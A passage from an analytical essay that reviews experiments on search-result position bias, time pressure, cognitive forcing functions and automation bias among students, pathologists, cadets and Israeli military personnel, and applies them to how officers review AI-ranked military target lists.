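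The links the students clicked had an average position of 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed one. If the students had clicked the same links regardless of position, the average on a reversed page of ten would have risen to 8.34 (11 minus 2.66). The actual rise was only about a quarter as large.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, ran a similar test with 30 science undergraduates in Dublin. The students answered 16 computing questions on an imitation of Google that showed each list in either normal or reversed order. The table gives the share of first clicks that each link received:

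| | Shown first | Shown tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's top result | 70% | 10% |
| Google's tenth result | 41% | 2% |

Clicks on the top-ranked result fell by 60 percentage points when it was moved to the bottom. When the tenth result took first place instead, clicks on that position fell by only 29 points. Quality still mattered, since the top-ranked result got five times as many clicks as the tenth when each was at the bottom.

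Some of the students who clicked Google's tenth result may not have made a mistake, because several pages can answer a question like "Who invented Java?" Keane and colleagues asked 14 other students to rank the results from shuffled lists. On average, their rankings agreed closely with Google's (r² = 0.91), but some lists had one outstanding link and others had several good ones. Target lists are different, because a crane is never an acceptable substitute for a launcher.

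People may also find it hard to tell when results are poorly ordered. In *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results* (2009), Bar-Ilan, Keenoy and colleagues showed 65 users a search engine's top ten results in the original order and in an artificial one. The users only slightly preferred the original.

### The examination model

Researchers often explain these results with a model that multiplies two chances:

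chance of choosing an item = chance of examining its position × chance of accepting it once examined

Suppose a search returns two results. Searchers click the weaker one 40 per cent of the time when they examine it, and the better one 60 per cent of the time. The weaker result is listed first and everyone examines it, but only half go on to examine the second. The weaker result then has a 40 per cent chance of being clicked, and the better one has a 30 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.6). If everyone examined both, the chances would be 40 and 60 per cent. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because a searcher can click both results or neither.

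An officer with one strike has to choose differently. If he reads down the list and stops at the first entry he finds acceptable, he takes the weaker entry, listed first, 40 per cent of the time. He reaches the better one in the other 60 per cent of cases and accepts it in 60 per cent of those, so he takes it 36 per cent of the time. He still chooses the weaker entry more often, even though he always reads on after a rejection. Psychologists call this habit of stopping at the first acceptable option "satisficing".

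In the model, a low position reduces a strong entry's chance of being accepted more than a weak one's. If only half of the people examine the second place, an entry there that they would accept 90 per cent of the time loses 45 percentage points, while one they would accept 20 per cent of the time loses ten. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* found a similar pattern in hotel searches, where a poor position hurt higher-class hotels more. It used data from about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity and from randomised experiments.

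The simple model assumes that an entry's position doesn't affect whether people accept it after examining it. If they trust the order, it does:

| | Weaker entry, first | Better entry, second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half examine the second entry | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Everyone examines both | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Everyone examines both, and first place adds 0.25 to acceptance | 0.65 | 0.60 |

An army could fix the problem in the top row by requiring officers to open both files. In the bottom row, officers already read both files and still favour the weaker entry because the software put it first, so the requirement wouldn't help.

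An experimenter can't tell the two explanations apart from clicks alone. If people click a link 60 per cent of the time in first place and 30 per cent of the time in second, half of them may never have looked at the second place, or they may all have looked but been half as willing to accept the link there. The experimenter also has to find out what people examined before they chose.

### Not looking further, or trusting the order

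Eye tracking provides some of this information. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, had independent judges rate the links, and then counted how often students clicked only one of the top two:

| | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal order, first link more relevant | 19 | 1 |
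| Normal order, second link more relevant | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped, first link more relevant | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped, second link more relevant | 10 | 7 |

Across both groups, the more relevant link got 34 of 36 such clicks when it was first, but only 9 of 24 when it was second. Students looked at the top two links about equally often, so Joachims and colleagues suggest that the students trusted Google's ability to rank.

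Other data in the same paper suggest that trust may not be the whole explanation. When 29 students who saw unaltered results clicked the first link, they had looked at the second beforehand only 57 per cent of the time. The eye tracker missed some glances, since it recorded a look at the first link in only 91 per cent of these cases. Even so, many students clicked the first link without having seen the second. A better test of trust would count only the pages where a student had looked at both links before clicking. The statistical tests (p = 0.003 in each group) also treat every click as independent, although the clicks came from only 11 students.

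Other evidence on trust is mixed. Eszter Hargittai said of her Northwestern University study that many students think "Google placed it number one, so, of course it's credible" (White, 2010, *Young people give Google, other top brand search results too much credibility*). But Keane and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which people shown simple text lists of results still favoured the top ones. They think satisficing fits their own findings better than trust does, because students sometimes searched to the bottom of the list.

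The largest experiment suggests that people favour top results because looking further takes effort. The travel company Expedia showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others the hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) used the random lists to measure the effect of position alone. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months, according to Ursu's 2016 dissertation of the same title. Customers were more likely to click a hotel near the top of a random list, but once they had clicked it, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Ursu puts the average effect of position at the equivalent of $1.92, which is modest for a hotel booking and smaller than earlier estimates from non-randomised lists.

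Customers might still have clicked the top hotels because they expected them to be better. Ursu tested this using Expedia's advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which appeared at certain positions in the list and moved the hotels below them down by one. Customers clicked a hotel less often when an advertisement appeared just above it, even though the advertisement gave no information about that hotel's quality. This was probably because reaching the hotel took more effort, but the advertisement may also have distracted them.

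When Expedia used its usual order, by contrast, customers who clicked on a hotel were more likely to book it if it was placed higher. Expedia had put the hotels that customers were likely to want at the top, so this pattern does not show that customers trusted the ranking. An army studying its officers' approvals would also struggle to separate trust in a ranking from its quality unless it randomised some lists.

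The Google and Expedia results are compatible, because clicking a search result is a decision to open a page, not to act on what it says. Trust in the order may influence which page people open, and the content may guide what they do after reading it. In the rocket case, the officer might open the orchard file first because it is at the top, then reject the truck after seeing the crane. The order would do the most damage if the officer never opened a file.

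Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski replicated the test of normal, swapped and reversed orders with 25 students in Hamburg in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018). Google's top result got about 80 per cent of first clicks in its usual place, 55 per cent in second place and 50 per cent in last place. In Dublin, it had got only 10 per cent in last place. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

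Most of the Hamburg students were studying library and information science or related subjects, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the relevance of the links themselves after finishing each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but students who had just clicked a link and found the answer had a reason to rate it highly, which could exaggerate the importance of relevance. Position still had a significant effect on clicks, so training may reduce this effect without removing it.

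These experiments used ordinary lists of links or hotels. People might trust a list more if an AI assistant has ordered and explained it, or the explanation might give them something to check.

### Searching under a time limit

In 2015 Anita Crescenzi, Diane Kelly and Leif Azzopardi asked 43 people to research four topics each. They gave half of them five minutes per topic and the others as long as they wanted. Those with the limit didn't look as far down each page of results and spent less time on it. They also submitted queries more often and opened fewer documents per query.

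Time pressure reduced the number of options people examined, which supports part of Sharkey's argument. But the researchers didn't rearrange the results, so this experiment can't show whether hurried people also accepted more wrong first entries. Every group of Hamburg students had the same three-minute limit per task, so that experiment can't show what effect the limit had.

People need extra time when the results are badly ordered. Students in Hamburg spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page of results and 16.5 seconds on a normal one. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, varied the position of the result that people needed. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and still found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular website. A deadline would reduce the extra time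 people have to compensate for a bad order.

The examination model shows when haste and ranking make each other worse. Suppose a hurried officer has time to examine only one of two trucks, and would accept the crane 40 per cent of the time and the launcher 60 per cent of the time. The chances of a strike on each are then as follows:

| Order of the list | Crane | Launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crane first | 40% | 0% |
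| Random order | 20% | 30% |
| Launcher first | 0% | 60% |

A ranking helps this officer if the software puts the launcher first more than half the time. When the software is wrong, the officer never sees the better option and does worse than with a shuffled list. Sharkey's worry about haste and ranked lists is therefore justified when the wrong option is listed first. Across all lists, a hurried officer may still do better with a good ranking than without one.

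### From links to targets

Web users risk little by clicking a poor link because they can go back, try another or type a new query. The students in the Google experiment averaged about two queries per question. An officer can't undo a missile strike, so he has far more reason to check before choosing. The students' readiness to click the first link is better evidence about which file an officer would open first than about which truck he would attack.

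An army can also require reviewers to open every file, whereas people using a search engine can skip results. If reviewers read all the files, position no longer affects which ones they examine, and any remaining effect comes from their trust in the ranking. Ursu's results suggest that this effect could be small, but choosing a hotel is much easier than judging a target, and the airline pilots who explored other routes sometimes still returned to the poor one the computer had suggested. Reviewers also need enough time to follow the rule. At a minute per file, the duty officer can open only four of the five files before the launcher would normally leave, and the unread one will probably be the last on the list.

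Web users also find out within seconds when a link is useless and can trust the next ranking a little less, but officers often lack that feedback. Keane and colleagues warn that search engines that learn from clicks can keep promoting a page partly because it is already at the top. Targeting software that learned from approvals could do the same with targets. If officers approved the orchard because it was first, the software would treat their approval as evidence that trucks of that kind are launchers.

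An army that shuffled its lists in an exercise could also find out which remedy it needs by letting some reviewers choose which files to open and requiring others to read them all. If the top-ranked option lost its advantage in the second group, the army would need to give its reviewers more time or quicker access to the files. If the advantage persisted, more reading time alone wouldn't be enough, and the army might also have to hide the order.

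## AI advice under a time limit, and the effect of judging first

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether 28 pathology professionals would accept more of an AI's mistakes under a time limit. Wrong advice led them to abandon correct judgements equally often with and without the limit, but the resulting errors were larger under the limit, and the advice seemed to influence their estimates more.

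### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The 28 participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. Fifteen of the participants had more than 15 years' experience. They first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, ten images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on many of the others.

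Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. The average errors below are in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
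| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

In all, wrong advice led people to change a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, and correct advice led them to correct a mistake in 29.

Haste could still have affected how often these reversals happened, despite the identical counts. Even if we treat every assessment as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer reversals under the countdown to 4 points more. It is also uncertain whether the countdown made errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues only describe the larger errors that occurred under it, because they had too few cases for their usual tests. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of this size nearly one time in five.

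The 7 per cent figure may also understate how easily the experts were misled. Wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement only when the expert starts out right and the AI is wrong, but Rosbach and colleagues divide by all 560 assessments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people's trust affects their use of AI, instead measures how often people switch when they initially disagree with the AI and the AI is wrong. If the pathologists had faced 152 such cases, their rate would have been 25 per cent.

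On average, experts who had the AI's estimate and ten seconds were closer to the truth than experts who worked alone without a countdown. But everyone used the AI in the second round, on images they had already seen, and no group repeated the task without it, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Some of the 38 reversals could also be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who says 23 per cent one day might say 27 per cent two weeks later regardless of the AI's estimate.

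### Measuring the pull of advice

Counting reversals misses people who move towards the machine's answer without adopting it. Psychologists measure this movement with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 10 per cent, the AI estimates 60, and she settles on 20. She has moved 10 of the 50 points towards the AI's estimate, so her weight is 0.2. The advice doubled her estimate, but she still rejected the AI's answer because she stayed below the 25 per cent line. A colleague who starts at 22 per cent, is advised 47 and settles on 27 also has a weight of 0.2. His change is smaller than hers, but only his counts as a reversal because it crosses the line.

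Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). They also used a regression to estimate how much the experts' first estimates and the AI's advice each contributed to the final answer. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, but they compared these weights by eye, without a statistical test.

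Part of this pull may not be anchoring. The first measure ignores the direction of a move, so it can record reliance when someone moves away from the advice. An expert who goes from 30 to 25 per cent after seeing advice of 40 scores 0.25. The regression avoids this problem, but it could also pick up the expert's own corrections. The expert and the AI are looking at the same tissue, so a second look might bring a poor first estimate closer to the truth, and therefore often closer to the AI's answer, even if the expert never saw that answer. First estimates under the countdown were less accurate, which left more room for such corrections.

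The experts took some account of the advice's quality. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced participants relied on it less. The weight was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, although only two people had under five years' experience.

The countdown has a small effect compared with seeing advice. Suppose an officer who has read the file would put the chance that the orchard truck is a launcher at 40 per cent, but sees the software's score of 0.91 before making an estimate. If the officer gives the score as much weight as participants gave the AI's advice without a countdown, the estimate rises to 61 per cent. With the weight participants gave it under a countdown, the estimate rises to 64 per cent. The score adds more than 20 points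 and the haste adds only 3 or 4, so haste will change the decision only in close cases.

### More time for doubtful advice

Other research gives Sharkey's view of time more support. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. For each student, participants saw ten facts, such as absences and past failures, and an AI prediction. The researchers told participants the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but secretly reversed eight correct predictions out of 36. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants couldn't move on early.

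The same people rejected the reversed predictions, which were wrong, 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. Based on the researchers' confidence interval, the extra 15 seconds could have raised the rejection rate by anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

Nobody can spend longer on every case without handling fewer cases, so Rastogi and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of time. For a question with two possible answers:

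accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × how often people then agree with it) + (share where it is wrong × how often people then disagree with it)

If extra time raises disagreement with wrong advice by 19 percentage points, overall accuracy rises by 7.6 points when the AI is wrong in 40 per cent of cases, but by only about 1 point when it is wrong in 5 per cent. Any losses from people rejecting correct advice reduce these gains. It therefore makes sense to spend more time on cases where the AI is less sure, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

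A second experiment with 479 people tested this policy. Participants had three facts about each student that the AI lacked.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
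| As above, and told how sure the AI was | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone had almost no effect. It helped somewhat when people also knew that the AI was unsure, but no group was told this without also getting extra time, so the warning may account for most of the benefit. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

The comparison with people who had no AI is less favourable to Sharkey's remedy. On the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, the unaided group and the groups with extra time all had 25 seconds. The unaided group was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for people who saw the wrong advice, or 44 per cent with the warning. The extra time didn't undo the effect of the suggestion. Similarly, the airline pilots had 22 minutes per case and still sometimes returned to the computer's poor route.

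The first experiment may have overstated the benefit of extra time because the researchers created the AI's mistakes by reversing predictions it had originally got right. The facts on the screen were therefore usually evidence against the false answer. The AI's own mistakes in the second experiment were probably less obvious.

A policy that gave the officer less time to check entries when the software was more confident would also fail in the rocket case. The crane has the highest score on the list, so the officer would have the least time to check it, even though it needs checking most.

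### Whether haste increases reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice, and whether it might help to answer before seeing the advice. Crowdworkers used a set of rules to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens based on the aliens' symptoms. An AI suggested the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some people saw the suggestion with the task, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

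In an experiment with 316 people, about half worked with two timers on the screen, one for the whole 20-minute session and one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. When the second timer ran out, it turned red and kept counting, but nothing else happened. "Poor advice" in the table includes the second-best medicines, which earned half a point for accuracy.

| | Advice first | Own answer first | No AI |
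| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed poor advice, no timers | 41% | 36% | – |
| Followed poor advice, timers | 59% | 44% | – |
| Seconds per puzzle, no timers | 76 | 79 | 86 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timers | 41 | 55 | 44 |
| Accuracy, no timers | 77% | 79% | 66% |
| Accuracy, timers | 74% | 76% | 51% |

People who saw the advice first followed poor suggestions significantly more often when they were timed (p = 0.008). But the timers also made people without advice much less accurate, so advice was more valuable under time pressure, even though people checked it less.

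An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase in reliance on AI advice under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked with a timer kept up their pace after it was gone. This may have hidden the effect of time pressure. It also matters for armies, because officers who learn to review quickly during an intense week may keep doing so when they have more time.

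Research is divided on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring people's dependence on AI coding tools, calls the evidence that it does "robust" and lists work by Rosbach and colleagues in support. Rosbach and colleagues themselves describe the findings as mixed. They cite a 2008 experiment in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and a 2022 experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which they relied on it less.

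Some of the disagreement may come from when people are rushed. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and others shortened different stages of a task in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving people less time for their first answer didn't consistently increase their reliance on the AI. Giving them less time after they saw the advice usually reduced it, presumably because they kept their first answer. People under time pressure may therefore tend to keep whichever answer they have first, whether it came from the AI or from their own judgement.

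### Judging first, waiting and asking

Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", interventions that interrupt a quick judgement to make people think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them:

- **Judging first:** people answered, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
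- **Waiting:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request:** the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

The 199 crowdworkers looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. The AI named an ingredient and ranked its top four replacements, with figures for each. It chose the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time, so all four replacements were then for the wrong thing. This is like a target list that has five carefully ranked trucks but omits the launcher.

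| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with one of the three remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The remedies more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people did far better on those questions without any AI. The three remedies didn't differ significantly from one another.

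Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also made less use of good advice. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67 per cent of the time with a remedy. That is roughly an even trade for meals, but for targets it depends on how serious each mistake is, and an army might be willing to miss some launchers to avoid bombing one house.

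Participants rated the versions with a remedy as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but not more difficult. When the advice was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so officers' preferences would be a poor guide to which display is safest. When the AI was wrong, the remedies led people who enjoy effortful thinking to give significantly more fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement). Other people got better at spotting the ingredient but did not improve significantly on the full answer.

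The extra time needed to answer first is clearest in the alien puzzles. With timers running, people who answered before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 seconds for those who saw the advice first. At that pace, they would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29. They would follow poor advice about four times instead of seven, partly because they followed it less readily and partly because they would see fewer puzzles. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent among people prone to over-reliance. It slowed the others down and gave them little benefit.

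Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when shown a partial AI solution than when given no explanation, but a complete solution worked better still, so withholding information doesn't always help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make their work worse, and an officer listening to two radios has little attention to spare for an extra step.

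Most of these results come from crowdworkers, who may know less than experts and so be less able to check the AI's advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, compared crowdworkers with experienced tutors. When shown only an incorrect label from the AI, crowdworkers were wrong in 76 per cent of cases and tutors in 66 per cent.

### Using the remedies on a ranked list

These experiments tested judging first, waiting and advice on request, always with an AI that recommended a single answer. None involved choosing a target, and none tested shuffled lists, planted errors or hourly limits as remedies. Applying their findings to target lists is therefore an inference.

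The closest match to judging first is to hide the ranking until the officer has read the files in no particular order and recorded a choice. The duty officer has no time to read all five files, but could do this with the orchard and depot files alone, shown side by side as the flight-planning experiment suggested. The officer would know that these were the software's top two options but not which was ranked first.

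Recording first choices also lets the army see how its officers behave when they disagree with the software. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, measures how often people's final answers are right when they initially disagreed with the AI. An army could calculate the same figure for exercises, where it knows the correct answers, to identify officers who abandon good judgements as well as those who stick to bad ones.

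A stricter version keeps the officer's judgement separate from the software's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that decisions are more accurate when an AI and a person assess each case independently, and a person then approves the final choice, than when the person receives the AI's advice before deciding. Suppose the software's first entry is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and an officer who hasn't seen the ranking would make the same mistake in 20 per cent of those. If a strike requires both to agree, 2 cases in 100 end in a wrong strike. If the officer sees the ranking first and accepts 60 per cent of its mistakes, 6 cases in 100 end in a wrong strike. The benefit is smaller if the same blurred image tends to mislead both, and the army still needs a rule for cases where the officer and the software disagree.

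Shuffling entries with nearly equal scores only slightly lowers the chance that the first entry is right. If the scores are well calibrated, always putting the orchard first gives a 91 per cent chance that the first entry is a launcher. Putting the depot first half the time lowers this to 89.5 per cent. The quarry, at 0.71, should stay below both. Shuffling doesn't make anyone read more files, so a hurried officer would still take whatever came first, but it would stop a near tie from looking like a clear preference.

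Planted errors could keep reviewers alert as well as test them. But catch rates may overstate how well reviewers spot real errors if the planted ones are easier to see, as they probably were in the experiments on predicting students' results. Planted errors should therefore be drawn from the software's past mistakes where possible. Rastogi and colleagues also limited how many predictions they reversed, for fear that participants would stop trusting the AI. Planting a target on a live list is dangerous because the system must block the strike if a reviewer approves it, so it is safer to start with an exercise.

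A limit on cases per hour gives reviewers more time for each case but doesn't ensure they use it. A limit of 15 would allow four minutes per target, but the officer who told Bloomberg he could sign off on 80 an hour might approve each one just as fast and wait for the next. Somebody, or some software, would also have to decide which 15 of the 80 targets a person sees. If the software sends the top 15, its ranking has more influence than before, and no reviewer will look at the other 65.

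## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, civilian professionals or crowdworkers. Soldiers might behave differently, because they have trained for such decisions and have more reason to think about the consequences of a mistake. In recent studies, American, Israeli and Australian military personnel showed little deference to machines, and the Israelis preferred human advice. But participants in these studies judged one case at a time rather than choosing from a ranked list.

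### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

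The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide. The third row is a rough estimate from the published figures.

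| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after starting with the right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows differ because their percentages are based on different totals. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 per cent. But the AI gave wrong advice in only about half of those rounds, and counting only that half roughly doubles the rate. The researchers' statistical model counts only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

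Even the modelled rates include people who had already given the same wrong answer as the advice, so it couldn't have misled them. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about one in ten of their correct answers and civilians about one in three.

A score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, so some of the civilians' switching may have been reasonable. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

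The figure for rejecting correct advice is not very informative, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, got the same identification from the AI and kept the answer therefore appears to count as having rejected correct advice.

The totals support this reading. The 44.4 per cent represents 229 of the 516 rounds. If the AI was right in about 258 rounds and the cadets started with the right answer 77 per cent of the time, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those 258. That leaves about 30 real rejections out of some 60 opportunities, whereas counting all 229 rounds as rejections would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that cadets who disagreed with the AI were more likely to resist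 good advice than to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. They accept that their experiment can't prove this, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. West Point also selects its students, and only 45 per cent of the 529 invited cadets finished the survey, for a little course credit.

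The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but this doesn't explain the difference either. In the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 paper on the original civilian survey reported a more complicated relationship. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most, but that group was very small, as only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. If this pattern holds for armies, a short introductory course might make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

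The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when they said it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference, so by this measure the cadets weren't averse to AI in particular.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that tells its officers that the targeting software has passed extensive tests may therefore lead them to approve more of the software's mistakes as well as more of its correct proposals. A high place on a list might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

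### The USS Vincennes

Armies also have reason to worry about people who override a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues believe the crew of the USS Vincennes did this on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

According to the US Navy's investigation that year, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible threat.

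The crew acted against the machine's data, but it isn't clear that anyone distrusted the machine. The plane's altitude didn't appear on the large displays in front of the captain, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and report it. Once a crew member had called the aircraft an F-14, others seem to have interpreted new information to fit. Similarly, experiments with time limits found that hurried people may keep their first answer.

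On the Vincennes, a person made the first identification, and the crew, under stress, disregarded Aegis data that could have corrected it. When the first identification comes from a machine, as with a ranked target list, the same stress could lead an officer to accept it despite a photograph of a crane.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting display

Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech used a much more realistic display in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated decisions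 in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In his Carnegie Endowment essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming that officers will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

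The result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It doesn't follow that they check a computer's proposals well. Suppose a similar experiment included both correct and mistaken targets, with these invented approval rates:

| | Correct targets approved | Mistaken targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed by human analysts | 90% | 85% |
| Proposed by software | 75% | 70% |

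These officers barely distinguish correct proposals from wrong ones, whether a person or the software proposes the target. They approve 70 per cent of the software's mistakes, nearly as often as they approve its correct proposals. They also approve the software's proposals 15 percentage points less often than those from people, which looks like algorithm aversion. Comparing approval rates for human and machine proposals can't show how well officers screen out mistakes unless the researchers know which proposals are wrong.

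Officers who approve software's proposals less often than analysts' aren't necessarily biased against software. They would be if the software's proposals were at least as good. But an officer may reasonably expect to question an analyst, and may want better evidence before approving a strike that could kill many civilians.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants in more detail why a target had been proposed. Shereshevsky writes that this eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, makes the more cautious claim that explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

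A reader who had looked at the paper commented under Schneier's post that the explanations consisted of three pieces of source data. The commenter added that men, political conservatives, and participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If this second-hand summary is right, approval depended partly on who was deciding, and an army that wanted consistent review would have to consider more than its software.

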